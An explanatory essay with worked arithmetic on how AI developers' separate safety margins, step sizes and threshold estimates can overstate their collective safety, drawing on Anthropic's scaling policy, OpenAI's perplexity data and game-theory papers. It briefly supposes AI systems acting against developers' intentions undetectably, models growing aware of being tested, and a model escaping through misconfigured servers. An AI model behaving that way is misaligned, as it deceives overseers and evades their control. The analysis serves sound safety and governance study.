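# Why AI developers' separate safety margins can overstate their collective safety

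## What is a cautious step, and what is its safety margin?

Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind build AI systems in stages. Each trains a system somewhat more capable than its last, tests it, watches how it behaves in use, and then starts on the next. One reason to work in stages is that nobody knows how capable a system can become before existing controls stop working. Safeguards against misuse might fail, or a system might act against its developers' intentions in ways they can no longer detect. A careful company therefore keeps its stages small and tries to stay well short of the point where it believes serious trouble begins. Its safety margin is the distance it keeps from that point.

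Several companies are doing this at the same time, and each works out its own margin. Even if each is careful, it can be unclear whether their margins protect anyone once they are all moving forward together. Answering that requires a few terms and one short calculation, which are easiest to follow for a developer working alone.

### A developer on a line

Someone walking across a plateau in thick fog cannot see the edge ahead, but can count paces and stop every so often to check that the ground is still firm.

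The walker's distance from the start stands for the *capability level*, or how advanced an AI system is. Measuring capability on a single line is a simplification, because real systems are strong in some respects and weak in others. The edge is the *danger threshold*, the capability level beyond which current safeguards fail and serious harm follows. Better safeguards move the edge further away, so a developer can gain room by improving them as well as by walking slowly. A *step* is the increase in capability that a developer makes before it stops to test and observe. The *frontier* is the highest capability level that any developer has reached, which is the walker's position when there is only one walker on the plateau.

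The *safety margin* is the distance a developer leaves between its next system and its estimate of the danger threshold. If a developer at level 50 plans a system at 52 and estimates the threshold at 80, its margin is 28. But the estimate could be wrong, and if the true threshold is 51, the system will cross it despite the large margin.

Problems may also take a while to appear, so the pause after a step matters as much as the step's length. The *waiting time* is how long a developer pauses after a step to let problems appear. The *overshoot* is how far the frontier has moved past the danger threshold when someone notices the first warning. Suppose the threshold is at 51, the developer steps from 50 to 52, and the resulting harm takes seven months to become visible. A developer that waits three months between steps sees nothing wrong, moves to 54 in month three and to 56 in month six, and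 gets its warning in month seven with an overshoot of 5. If it had waited eight months, it would still have been at 52 when the warning came, with an overshoot of 1. A lone developer that waits longer than problems take to appear can never overshoot by more than one step.

### The chance that one step crosses

A developer that cannot see the threshold can still have a view about where it is likelier to lie. Let F(x) be the probability that the threshold lies at or below level x, and suppose that the developer has reached level s and that s has proved safe. That rules out every location up to s and leaves a probability of 1 − F(s) for everything beyond. A step of size d crosses the threshold if it lies between s and s + d, which had a probability of F(s + d) − F(s) at the outset. So the chance that the step crosses, given that s is safe, is

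(F(s + d) − F(s)) / (1 − F(s)).

Suppose a threshold is equally likely to be anywhere in the next 100 units, and the present level is 0. Then F(x) is x/100, and a step of 2 crosses the threshold with probability (0.02 − 0) / (1 − 0), or 2%. A developer can also decide what chance of disaster it will accept and use the formula to find the longest step within that limit. Here, a "cautious" step is any step that stays within the limit.

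The 2% chance rises as the developer advances. After 50 units without harm, the threshold must lie in the remaining 50, so the same step now carries a chance of 2/50, or 4%. At level 90 it carries 20%. To stay at 2% from level 50, the developer has to halve its step to 1. This example has a rising *hazard rate*, which is the chance that the threshold lies in the next small stretch, given that the developer has not met it so far. If the developer instead thinks that the next unit is always equally dangerous, the hazard rate is constant, and at 1% per unit a step of 2 always carries about 2%. If it thinks that most of the danger lay early on, the hazard rate falls, and it can lengthen its step as it advances without harm.

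Small chances also accumulate. In the 100-unit example, ten steps of 2 from level 0 have a combined 20% chance of crossing, although no single step has more than a 2.5% chance.

The formula holds only if s has proved safe. Suppose the developer goes from 0 to 2 and then to 4 before any problem at 2 could have appeared. The chance that it is now past the threshold is 4%, because it doesn't yet know whether 2 was safe. A developer that reports 2% for its latest step because nothing has gone wrong yet is treating 2 as safe before it could have found out.

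### A step and a buffer in a company's policy

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, put numbers on such steps and margins in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023). The policy defined a series of "AI Safety Levels", each describing dangerous capabilities and the safeguards that the company must have ready before training or releasing a model that has them. Anthropic undertook to test for the next level's capabilities after every fourfold rise in *effective compute*, which is roughly the computing power that a model would have needed without any improvement in training techniques. It would also run the tests every three months, to catch gains from fine-tuning and new tools. The tests were meant to give early warning, and Anthropic aimed for a sixfold buffer in effective compute between the capabilities that triggered the warning and those that worried the company.

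The fourfold rise is a step, and the sixfold buffer serves as its margin. A model that narrowly misses setting off the alarm at one test can grow at most fourfold before the next, which leaves it below the level of concern by a factor of at least 6/4, or 1.5. (Three months was the longest allowed gap between tests, and training could continue while the tests ran.) The policy called the failure that the buffer was meant to prevent "overshooting", and it had a procedure in case the buffer failed. Staff would lock down access to the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and senior executives would meet to decide whether the danger called for deleting them.

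All of this concerned Anthropic's own models. Under the policy, Anthropic measured risk against a baseline that deliberately excluded other companies' language models, reasoning that a competitor's dangerous model does not make one's own acceptable. That seems right as a rule against excuses, but it also meant that a competitor's progress would not have changed the step or the buffer.

Anthropic has since given up both numbers. According to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), it dropped the sixfold buffer in October 2024 because the science of testing was not mature enough to support a confident figure. That revision kept the fourfold compute interval but extended the three-month interval to six months, because quarterly testing had crowded out more thorough work. Version 3.4, in effect from 8 July 2026, contains no fixed compute step and no numerical buffer. Anthropic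 instead publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, and adds a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) repeats the three-to-six-month schedule. For the industry as a whole, the policy recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that their systems will not lead to catastrophe. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz concluded that a design this flexible depends on trusting the company.

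Dropping a number that nobody could justify has some merit, but an outsider can no longer work out how long a step Anthropic allows itself. A reporting schedule is a poor substitute, because how far a developer advances in six months depends on its speed. METR, an independent research organisation, investigated Anthropic's internal research in 2026. It estimated that benchmark scores for the company's models had been growing since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. If those scores are a fair guide to capability level, Anthropic's models now advance nearly as much in six months as they did in a year before.

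Even a threshold that a company has defined in writing can be hard to locate. The 2026 policy has one for AI that dramatically accelerates AI research, defined roughly as a doubling in the rate of progress that plausibly owes a good deal to automation. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who compared the policy with METR's findings and thought Anthropic had probably already crossed this threshold. According to the policy's changelog, the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". The danger threshold, which no one has observed, can hardly be easier to locate.

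### A published position on the line

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published a different sort of measurement, one of its own models' progress (International Business Times, *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric*, 2026). In the post, *Perplexity and Intelligence*, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released years of internal figures for a quantity called log-perplexity.

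Perplexity measures how uncertain a language model is, on average, about the next token (a word or a piece of one) in text it has not seen. The software vendor ZeroEntropy explains that a perplexity of 10 is like guessing among ten equally likely options. OpenAI gives the logarithm of perplexity for text from its internal code, and a lower figure means better prediction.

| Model | Log-perplexity | What OpenAI associates with it |
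|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | Fluent conversation; the basis of the first ChatGPT |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | Productive use of step-by-step reasoning |
| A recent model | about 0.76 | Groundbreaking results on open problems in mathematics |
| Models still to come | about 0.68 to 0.70 | Further major capabilities, of a kind not yet known |

The near end of that last range is 0.06 below the recent model, less than the 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Pachocki expects new capabilities that he cannot name and that developers may not be testing for, though he does not say that a danger threshold lies there. He also expects the main methods of checking a model's alignment (whether it pursues the aims its developers intended) to become less reliable, while models become more aware of being tested. He says explicitly that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which figures.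 He offers the measure partly as a basis for common limits on all developers.

Log-perplexity has some obvious faults as a measure of step size, and Pachocki lists several of them. It reflects only pretraining, the phase in which a model learns to predict a very large body of text. Training models to reason at length before they answer made them far more capable without lowering their log-perplexity. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz observed that GPT-5.2 scored about the same as GPT-4, a model almost three years older, so the measure missed most of the progress in those years. Equal drops in log-perplexity also don't represent equal gains in capability. No model can predict text perfectly, and close to the lowest possible log-perplexity, which is unknown, a small improvement would correspond to a large gain in capability. A developer that kept every step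 to 0.02 would therefore make larger and larger capability gains per step as it approached that limit.

Companies are also hard to compare because they test on different text and split it into tokens differently. Microsoft is an exception, because OpenAI allowed it to run its MAI-2 Base model on the same test set with the same tokenization rules. The model scored 0.819, close to the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. At least two developers' positions on one such line are now public, and OpenAI's recent model, at 0.76, is ahead.

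### Other walkers on the plateau

The formula for a single developer includes only that developer's own level, s, and step, d. But serious harm depends on the most advanced system anywhere. Another company may already have moved the frontier beyond s, and may move it again during the months the first developer has set aside for watching. The margin that one developer has computed may therefore not hold when others are also taking steps.

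Developers have come close to asking this in public. Anthropic says in its 2026 policy that it changed its approach because the overall risk depends on what many developers do. It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, those with the weakest protections "would set the pace". But Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), acknowledges in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that a company leading the field to set a good example also speeds the field up.

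The policy is about careful developers among careless ones. Amodei's point is closer to the case where every developer is careful, because it applies to a leader with good intentions, but it concerns the speed of the field, not the size of anyone's margin. An argument about developers who all keep margins they have calculated to be adequate has to combine the current debate about pacing AI with mathematical models and experiments in which several parties share a threshold that none of them can see.

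## How can margins that are each adequate be inadequate together?

When several developers share one danger threshold, the chance of crossing it depends on how far the frontier moves, no matter who moves it. A round is the time in which every developer takes one step. The formula for a lone developer also gives the group's chance of crossing the threshold during a round, if s is the frontier at the start of the round and s + d is the frontier at the end.

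In *Threatening thresholds?* (2017), the economist Florian Diekert applies the same formula to people who share a natural resource, such as a freshwater reservoir that seawater will ruin if its users draw more than some unknown amount. The threshold applies to the users' combined consumption, so five people who each draw 2 more units have together taken a step of 10. Capability levels don't add up this way. The danger to everyone depends on the highest level among the systems, so five systems at level 2 are not equivalent to one at level 10.

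Suppose five developers start at level 0, which is safe, and the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere in the next 100 units. All five know this. Mistaken or conflicting estimates would make the problem worse, but it arises even without them.

### Steps taken at the same time

If all five go from 0 to 2 at once, the frontier moves from 0 to 2 and the chance of crossing is 2%. Each developer computed 2% for its own step, which is also the right figure for the group.

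Because there is a single threshold, either all five developers cross it or none does, so the chance of a crossing stays at 2% however many developers have the same margin. If each developer had its own threshold, unrelated to the others, the chance that at least one would cross would be 1 − 0.98⁵, or 9.6%.

This result depends on the kind of danger. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models competing AI companies mathematically under two assumptions. The main version divides a fixed amount of danger among the companies, so adding a company doesn't change the total if all of them keep the same pace. In the alternative, each company's systems add their own danger, and the total rises with each added company in the cases Gan computes, which range from one to five companies. The alternative better fits an accident such as an AI model escaping because one company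 misconfigured its servers. Five developers are worse than one for accidents of that sort, but this is a separate argument from the one about a shared threshold.

If the five steps are instead 1, 1.5, 2, 2.5 and 3, the average is still 2, but the frontier moves to 3 and the chance of crossing is 3%. Only the developer with the longest step has computed the group's risk, and the most cautious one has computed a third of it. Its caution also doesn't reduce the group's risk, which would be 3% even if that developer had stayed at level 0. If the developer with the longest step stayed at level 0 instead, the risk would fall only to 2.5%, because the next-longest step would then set the frontier.

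A larger group is more likely to include a developer that takes a long step, but the effect is modest. If every developer picks its step at random between 1 and 3, the longest step averages 2 for one developer and about 2.7 for five. As long as all the developers start from the same level and step together, the group's chance never exceeds the highest chance any member has computed, so a limit that every member obeys also holds for the group.

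### Where the next step begins

After the first round the developers may stand at different levels, and it matters where each measures its next step from.

Suppose first that each developer steps from its own last model, and that all five repeat their unequal steps for ten rounds. They end up at 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30. The frontier is at 30, where the fastest developer would have taken it alone, and the group has run a 30% chance of crossing. The middle developer, adding up only its own ten steps, would calculate a 20% chance. Pace depends on how often a developer steps as well as how far, so one that steps 2 every three months will overtake one that steps 3 every six months.

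When a developer behind the leader takes a step, such as the one at 20 moving to 22, it crosses a range that the leader passed some time ago. If that range was safe, the step adds no danger. The developer's calculation overstates the danger of its own step and understates the danger that everyone is exposed to.

The economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh have published a game of this type with two firms. In the model of Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a firm's capability is the sum of its own past development, and the frontier is the higher of the two firms' capabilities. If both start level and one of them races at full speed, the frontier advances exactly as fast as it would if both did. The second racer contributes nothing to the danger. (Fudenberg and Koh are mainly interested in when firms would choose to hold back, which depends on their incentives.)

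The risk is different when the five developers take turns, each stepping from the frontier. The first goes from 0 to 2. The second starts from 2, using whatever it could learn from the first, and goes to 4. The third goes to 6, the fourth to 8 and the fifth to 10. Each developer's chance of crossing, assuming no earlier step crossed, is 2/100, 2/98, 2/96, 2/94 and 2/92 respectively, which ranges from 2% to about 2.2%. But the frontier has moved 10 units in one round, and the group has run a 10% chance of crossing.

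Nobody has made an arithmetical mistake. Each figure is the correct chance that one particular step crosses, provided that the earlier steps did not. The chances of getting through multiply to

98/100 × 96/98 × 94/96 × 92/94 × 90/92 = 90/100.

It would be a mistake to infer "this round carries about 2%" from "my step carries about 2%". Shortening the steps slightly, so that each carries exactly 2%, barely helps. The joint chance is then 9.6% in this round and every later one.

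The fifth developer's last model was at level 0 and its new one is at level 10, but it calls this a step of 2 because it measures from the frontier, which was at 8. In the second round, the first developer will go from 2 to 12. Each developer's models improve by about 10 units at a time, while each developer reports steps of 2. A developer that measured from its own last model would have called the jump from 0 to 10 a step of 10 and computed a 10% chance for it. Measuring from the frontier has some justification, since only the last 2 units are new to the world, but it relies on the earlier levels being as safe as they look.

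How completely do developers have to catch up for this to happen? Suppose that a developer, when its turn comes, can close only a share c of the gap between its own last model and the frontier before it adds its step of 2. With five developers taking turns, the frontier then settles into a pace of

10 / (5 − 4c) units per round.

When each developer steps from its own last model (c = 0), the frontier moves 2 units a round. It moves 3.3 units when developers first close half the gap to the frontier, 7.1 when they close nine-tenths of it, and 10 when they all step from the frontier (c = 1). Because the pace rises slowly at first, occasional borrowing between companies would distort their separate calculations fairly little. The effect is large only if they share nearly all their methods.

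It also requires that the companies' steps add up. Gan considers an idealised form of open source in which every company immediately publishes its findings about capabilities, so that all work from one shared frontier. The frontier's speed depends on the companies' average research effort, so five companies that each do the same amount of research move it no faster than one would. (They also choose to do much less research, because publication changes their incentives.) The model is reasonable if the companies mostly duplicate one another's work. The turn-taking example assumes the opposite, that no company repeats another's work. Real research presumably lies somewhere between these extremes, which would put the joint risk per round between 2% and 10%.

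A rule that sets a minimum distance from the estimated threshold would stop the sequence. Suppose all five developers estimate the threshold at 80, the frontier is at 70, and each refuses to build anything less than 8 units short of the estimate. Once the first developer goes to 72, the other four can see that no room remains, because they all measure from the same point. Even then, the smallest margin in the group determines how far the frontier moves, as the longest step did before. If one developer accepts a margin of 2, the frontier will go to 78, and the 8-unit margins the other four keep will protect no one. The problem is harder to see when a developer expresses its caution as a short step, or as a buffer large enough to cover its own growth until the next test, because its calculation leaves out the other developers, who can use up that room.

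### When warnings come late

So far we have assumed that everyone knows immediately whether a step crossed the threshold. Suppose instead that harm takes one full waiting time to appear, and that every developer waits that long after each of its own steps.

A lone developer this patient overshoots by at most one step of 2 units, and by 1 unit on average. Suppose instead that five developers at level 50 take turns stepping 2 units beyond the frontier, spaced evenly through the waiting time. The first crosses the threshold somewhere between 50 and 52, then stops to watch for a warning. While it watches, the other four step in turn to 54, 56, 58 and 60. All five have kept to their waiting time, but the frontier is at 60 when the first warning arrives. The overshoot is between 8 and 10 units, and 9 on average.

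The delay also makes individual developers underestimate their own risk, just as it does for a lone developer that steps again too soon. In the first round from level 0, the second and fifth developers each compute a 2.2% chance of ending their step beyond the threshold, but the true chances are 4% and 10%. A lone developer can avoid this error by waiting, but patient developers in a group still make it because each waits only after its own steps.

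Liski and Salanié (2026), in *Catastrophes, delays, and learning*, consider a decision-maker who pushes some quantity to untried levels, any of which may lead to a catastrophe after a random delay, so one may already be on its way. They call the danger already incurred the "legacy" of the past and show how to measure it from prior beliefs and the record of levels reached. In the present example, the legacy at the end of the first round is 2% for a lone developer and 10% for five that have taken turns.

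Because the delay is random, a period without incident can't completely rule out an earlier crossing. If a crossing has an even chance of showing within one waiting time, a lone developer that has stepped from 0 to 2 and waited without incident still faces about a 1% chance that trouble is under way. Liski and Salanié find that the best policy can be to stop experimenting for a time and resume later. That makes sense if the risk left by past steps gradually shrinks as time passes without incident.

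The same arithmetic applies to buffers. Suppose the buffer is the last 5 units before the threshold, where every system shows some harmless but recognisable fault, and that this fault also takes one waiting time to come to light. A lone developer can go at most 2 units into the buffer before it notices the fault, so it is still at least 3 units short of the threshold. Five developers taking turns can go up to 10 units past the start of the buffer before anyone notices the fault, which puts them up to 5 units beyond the threshold.

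Whether the size of an overshoot matters depends on what happens past the threshold. In Diekert's main model it doesn't matter, because drawing any amount of water over the limit ruins the reservoir. In a variant, the loss grows with the size of the overshoot, and if it grows steeply enough, a sole user does best to approach the threshold in several small steps. Size also matters in Fudenberg and Koh's game, where systems that have advanced beyond the available safety measures keep producing risk until safety catches up, even while the firms pause. The time this takes is the overshoot divided by the speed of safety progress. If safety gains 2 units a round, an overshoot of 2 takes one round to make up and an overshoot of 10 takes five. A real company could also withdraw a model, which the firms in the game cannot do, but withdrawal helps little if others have already copied the model or built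 on it.

The figures in Anthropic's 2023 policy illustrate the problem. The sixfold buffer had room for one fourfold step by a model that had narrowly missed triggering the alarm. But if a second developer started from the level Anthropic had then reached and took its own fourfold step before hearing of the alarm, the total increase would be sixteenfold, or about 2.7 times the level of concern. Five such steps in a row would produce a 1,024-fold increase.

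Smaller steps between tests help only up to a point. Anthropic thought it might later test after every twofold rise. Two such steps in a row would make a fourfold rise, which fits inside a sixfold buffer, but a third would make the rise eightfold and exceed it.

Anthropic's calculation concerned its own training runs, so none of this is a fault in it. A second developer could add a further fourfold step only if it had comparable methods and computing power. Two measures in the 2023 policy would also have made the sequence less likely. For models at the next safety level, Anthropic committed to restricting knowledge of its training techniques to staff who needed it, so that dangerous models would not proliferate. This makes it harder for other developers to build on its most advanced work. Anthropic also committed to telling other laboratories about serious threats, subject to legal and security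 constraints, which would warn them sooner.

### The same distance, whoever covers it

A serious objection to comparing 10% with 2% is that the two figures cover different amounts of progress. After one round, the five developers taking turns have reached level 10, while the lone developer has reached level 2, so the five have run more risk. After five rounds, the lone developer will also have reached level 10, with the same 10% chance of having crossed on the way.

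Diekert proves that the point holds for any distribution of a fixed threshold. Multiplying the survival chances for successive steps cancels all the intermediate levels, as it did the 98s and 96s above, and leaves only the start and the finish. Diekert concludes that if the size of the overshoot makes no difference, someone who means to explore a given distance may as well cover it in a single step, and should if they are at all impatient.

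Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner take the objection further in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024). At one point, they suppose that the future holds a series of dangerous experiments, each with its own fixed chance of catastrophe. In that case, faster progress makes the experiments happen sooner without changing the total risk.

Their main case is even less favourable to going slowly. In it, the danger comes from living with a technology and accumulates for as long as society remains at that stage. If the stretch from level 0 to level 10 carries a 1% risk in every round spent there, a lone developer who needs five rounds to get through runs a risk of about 4.9%. Five developers taking turns need only one round and run a risk of 1%. On this view the faster group is safer, provided that the next stage is safer than this one. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in a revised version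 of the paper, conclude that where risky technology already exists, the growth rate that minimises risk is typically above zero and may well be high.

The objection is correct when the threshold is fixed and warnings are instant. Five developers taking turns reach the same total risk as one, only sooner. Having more developers raises the total risk only if the extra time a slower pace allows would have reduced it.

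### When time buys safety

Time helps if people use it to improve safeguards, because better safeguards move the threshold outward. Suppose safety work moves the threshold by 2 units at the end of every round, whatever the developers do during the round.

The lone developer steps from 0 to 2. If the threshold was more than 2 units away, the developer doesn't cross it. The threshold then moves out by 2 and the developer steps forward by 2, so the gap returns to what it was after the first step. The same happens in every later round. The developer never gets closer to the threshold than it was after its first step, so its chance of ever crossing is the 2% chance of crossing on that step, however far it goes.

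Five developers taking turns together advance 10 units a round while the threshold advances 2, so they close the gap by 8 units a round. After r rounds, they have crossed the threshold if it was originally at most 8r + 2 units away. The total chance of a crossing is therefore 10% after the first round, 18% after the second and 26% after the third, and it reaches 100% by the thirteenth.

Comparing the risks of reaching the same level answers the objection. A lone developer reaches level 30 after 15 rounds, with a 2% chance of having crossed the threshold on the way. Five developers taking turns reach the same level after three rounds, with a 26% chance. If the threshold did not move, the chance would be 30% in both cases. The lone developer's route is safer only because 14 rounds of safety work come before its last step, compared with two for the five developers.

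Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge such a case, in which the hazard at any moment is the technology level multiplied by a factor that falls over time, as safety tools and policies improve regardless of how fast technology advances. If technology grows as the square root of time, the total hazard over the whole future is 2 and the chance of survival is e⁻², or about 14%. If it grows as time to the power of 1.5, the total hazard is infinite and the chance of survival is zero.

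In Gan's model, slowing down has two opposing effects. Part of the danger arises with each unit of capability gained, and the rest with each month a dangerous system is in use. Delay adds months, so if safety knowledge never grew, slowing down would only prolong the exposure. When knowledge does grow, each extra month also lowers the danger at all later capability levels. In Gan's baseline, a year of safety research cuts that danger to about 36% of what it would have been. Covering a fixed range of capability carries a 75% chance of catastrophe if it takes 18 months and a 47% chance if it takes 30. Gan took the main inputs from a scenario by AI Futures Project forecasters and chose the rate of safety learning to fit that scenario, so the percentages illustrate the mechanism but don't measure it.

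The safety threshold in Fudenberg and Koh's game also advances at a constant rate, slower than a firm's top speed. But unlike in the turn-taking example, the game's two firms each build on their own past work, so two racing firms outrun safety no faster than one. When developers build on each other's work, a group can outrun safety even if safety could keep up with each member alone.

Much therefore depends on what drives safety progress. If the five developers share safety work as freely as they share methods for raising capability, and each moves the threshold by 2 a round, the threshold moves by 10 and the gap stops closing. Safety progress may also depend on having more capable systems to study, or to do the research. To that extent, the slow developer gains less from its extra months, because it spends them with weaker systems. It seems unlikely that all safety work depends on more capable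 systems. Writing regulations, training inspectors and securing data centres all take months, and a more capable model doesn't necessarily shorten them much. But the argument holds only if some part of safety moves at its own pace, and that pace is slower than the group's.

### The cases and their conditions

In the table, "at once" means all five step together at the start of each round. The overshoot column assumes that warnings take one waiting time to arrive and that the threshold stays fixed. The last column assumes instant warnings and a threshold that moves outward by 2 each round. With a fixed threshold, every entry in that column would be 30%.

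| How the developers step | Chance each computes for its first step | Joint chance in the first round | Largest overshoot | Chance of crossing on the way to level 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One developer, steps of 2 | 2% | 2% | 2 | 2%, over 15 rounds |
| Five at once, steps of 2 | 2% | 2% | 2 | 2%, over 15 rounds |
| Five at once, steps of 1 to 3, each from its own last model | 1% to 3% | 3% | 3 | 12%, over 10 rounds |
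| Five in turn, steps of 2 from the frontier | 2% to 2.2% | 10% | 10 | 26%, over 3 rounds |

The figures in the bottom row require all of the following:

- One threshold applies to every developer, and the most capable system anywhere determines whether the group has crossed it.
- Each developer can start its step at the frontier or very near it.
- The steps cover new ground and don't repeat one another.
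- Developers limit the size or risk of their own next step, and no common stopping point binds them all.
- For the larger overshoot, the other developers must step before the first warning reaches them. The overshoot does extra damage only if harm grows with the distance past the threshold, or if a prompt warning would have allowed someone to limit it.
- For the higher risk over an equal distance, safety has to improve with time, and more slowly than the group advances.

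## What if developers disagree about where the danger begins?

The five developers who took turns all agreed on where the threshold might lie. Real companies form their own views from their own tests and models, so even competent, honest ones will disagree. Disagreement alone can use up much of the group's margin. To see why, suppose each developer builds only on its own last model and continues until it reaches its chosen stopping point.

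### Five honest estimates

In this example, the true threshold is 80. Each developer's estimate is 80 plus an error, and the errors follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) centred on zero, so estimates are as likely to be too low as too high. The standard deviation, σ, measures how large the errors tend to be. About two-thirds of them are smaller than σ, and about 95% are smaller than 2σ. Here σ is 4 units, and every developer keeps a margin m of 8 units, or 2σ, below its own estimate.

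Suppose the five developers estimate that the danger begins at 75, 78, 79, 82 and 86, which average 80. Each stops 8 units below its own estimate, at 67, 70, 71, 74 and 78. The developer with the most optimistic estimate stops last and sets the frontier at 78. That is only 2 units below the actual threshold of 80, although every developer believes it has left a margin of 8.

A developer crosses the threshold if its estimate is too high by more than m. Write Φ(x) for the share of a normal distribution that lies below the point x standard deviations above the mean. A developer then stays short of the threshold with probability Φ(m/σ). If the errors are independent, meaning that one developer's error reveals nothing about another's, all n developers stay short with probability Φ(m/σ)ⁿ. The chance that at least one crosses is therefore

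1 − Φ(m/σ)ⁿ.

With a margin of 2σ, a lone developer has a 2.3% chance of crossing the danger threshold, since Φ(2) is about 0.977. The chance that at least one developer crosses it is 10.9% with five developers and 20.6% with ten.

| Developers | Chance that at least one crosses, with margins of 2σ | Average distance from the frontier to the threshold | Margin each needs for a joint risk of 2.3% |
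|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3% | 2.0σ | 2.0σ |
| 2 | 4.5% | 1.4σ | 2.3σ |
| 5 | 10.9% | 0.8σ | 2.6σ |
| 10 | 20.6% | 0.5σ | 2.8σ |
| 100 | 90% | 0.5σ beyond it | 3.5σ |

Here n counts only developers with the money and skill to get near the threshold. A company that runs out of computing power at level 40 doesn't affect the result, however optimistic it is.

Each developer's 2.3% correctly describes its own risk, which makes the group's risk easy to miss. In September 2026, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, distanced the company from calls for a coordinated slowdown. According to ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026), he argued that every lab has the responsibility and the incentive to move at a safe pace, and can do so by itself. The developers in this model all do what Zuckerberg describes, yet five of them together still run nearly five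 times the risk that each has accepted.

One developer can't fix this alone. Anthropic raised its own standard in November 2026, when it delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's statement on the delay. But if one of the five modeled developers became so strict that it could never cross into danger, the joint risk would fall only from 10.9% to 8.8%.

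### How much wider the margins must be

Five developers must each cut their chance of crossing to about 0.46% to bring their combined risk back to 2.3%. Each then needs a margin of about 2.6σ, or 10.4 units where σ is 4. With ten developers, each needs about 2.8σ.

The extra margin each developer needs grows slowly with the number of developers, because the bell curve thins out faster and faster. Widening a margin from 2σ to 3σ makes a developer about 17 times less likely to cross into danger, and going from 3σ to 4σ makes it about 43 times less likely. When the number of developers doubles, each has to roughly halve its own risk to keep the collective risk the same, and each halving takes slightly less extra margin than the one before. In a large group of n developers, the most optimistic error averages roughly √(2 log n) standard deviations, a formula found in *On the cover time of the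 emerging giant* (2018), a paper on random graphs. Going from ten developers to a hundred adds only about 0.7σ to the margin each one needs.

That is reassuring only if large errors are as rare as the normal distribution implies. The 10.9% follows from five independent chances of 2.3%, whatever the distribution, but the size of the correction depends on the distribution's shape. Suppose the chance of an error larger than x fell with the cube of x, so that doubling x made it eight times less likely. Five developers would then have to make their margins 1.7 times as wide and ten developers 2.1 times, compared with 1.3 and 1.4 times under the normal distribution. Weather forecasters can learn how large their errors tend to be by comparing thousands of predictions with what happened. No AI developer has ever been able to check an estimate of the danger threshold this way, so both σ and the shape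 of the distribution are guesses.

Companies' tests against their own written thresholds hint at how large the uncertainty is. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's trials of how much its models help people working on biological protocols. Claude Opus 4 raised scores by a factor of 1.82 and Opus 4.5 by a factor of 1.97, just below the threshold of 2 that Anthropic had set in advance. Testers then judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The trials were small and the published results had no confidence intervals, so both the rise towards 2 and the later drop could be noise. In 2025 several developers announced that a new model had triggered an early warning, or that they could not rule out that it had crossed a capability threshold, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). If companies can't tell whether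 a finished model has crossed their own written threshold, σ for the danger threshold is unlikely to be small.

### Whether to act, and how far to go

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg named and modelled this selection of the most optimistic estimate in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). In their model, each of several agents can launch an initiative that affects everyone, and does so if it estimates that the initiative would serve the common good. When the initiative is in fact harmful, one large overestimate is enough to launch it, so a larger group is more likely to make the mistake even though nobody is selfish and the estimates are unbiased. The formula above applies, with the initiative's harmfulness in place of the margin. Four agents have about an even chance of launching something whose true value is one standard deviation below zero, just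 as four developers with margins of 1σ have about an even chance of crossing. Bostrom and colleagues compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the winner tends to be whoever most overvalued the item. They also show that agents can protect themselves without talking to one another if each asks what the initiative would be worth if its own estimate were the highest. In their example, a lone agent should act on any estimate above zero, but each of two agents should act only on an estimate above 0.54, and each of four only on one above 1. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) applies the curse to frontier AI companies and concludes that adding companies raises the odds of a catastrophic error even if all of them are pure altruists.

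Each AI developer has to decide how far to go, and one will go further than the rest. In *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities*, Weitzman (2015) analysed a similar choice about geoengineering. A single country could cheaply cool the whole planet by putting reflective particles into the stratosphere. If every country is free to add particles and none can remove them, the world gets the largest amount that any country prefers.

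The same happens to the frontier, and it erodes the margin even when nothing goes wrong. A group is unharmed if nobody acts on a harmful initiative, but five developers who all stay short of the threshold still leave, on average, a margin of 0.8σ at the frontier when each meant to leave 2σ. That leaves less room for a late warning, or for any developer that later starts from the new frontier.

Weitzman's countries differ in what they want, so the country that prefers the most cooling gets exactly what it wants at everyone else's expense. The most optimistic developer is worse placed, because it also wanted to stay 8 units short and has failed. Once it understands the problem, it has a reason of its own to keep a wider margin. That should make honest disagreement easier to deal with than a conflict of interest. (Developers who agree about the threshold but accept different risks are closer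 to Weitzman's countries.)

The most optimistic developer may also be able to see what agents in the unilateralist's curse have to imagine, which is that the others have held back. Developers reach their stopping points at different times, so the one that estimated 86 could notice, on its way from 74 to 78, that the other four had already stopped. If it knew they had stopped out of caution and not for lack of money, it could infer that its own estimate was probably too high. The developers could also pool their estimates before any of them got that far.

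### When everyone makes the same mistake

The 10.9% figure assumes that the developers' errors are independent. If all five instead rely on the same faulty measurement and arrive at the same wrong estimate, they all stop at the same level, and the joint risk is back to 2.3%. The developers who stepped at the same time and shared a single set of beliefs were in this position, which is why their separate figure of 2% was also right for the group.

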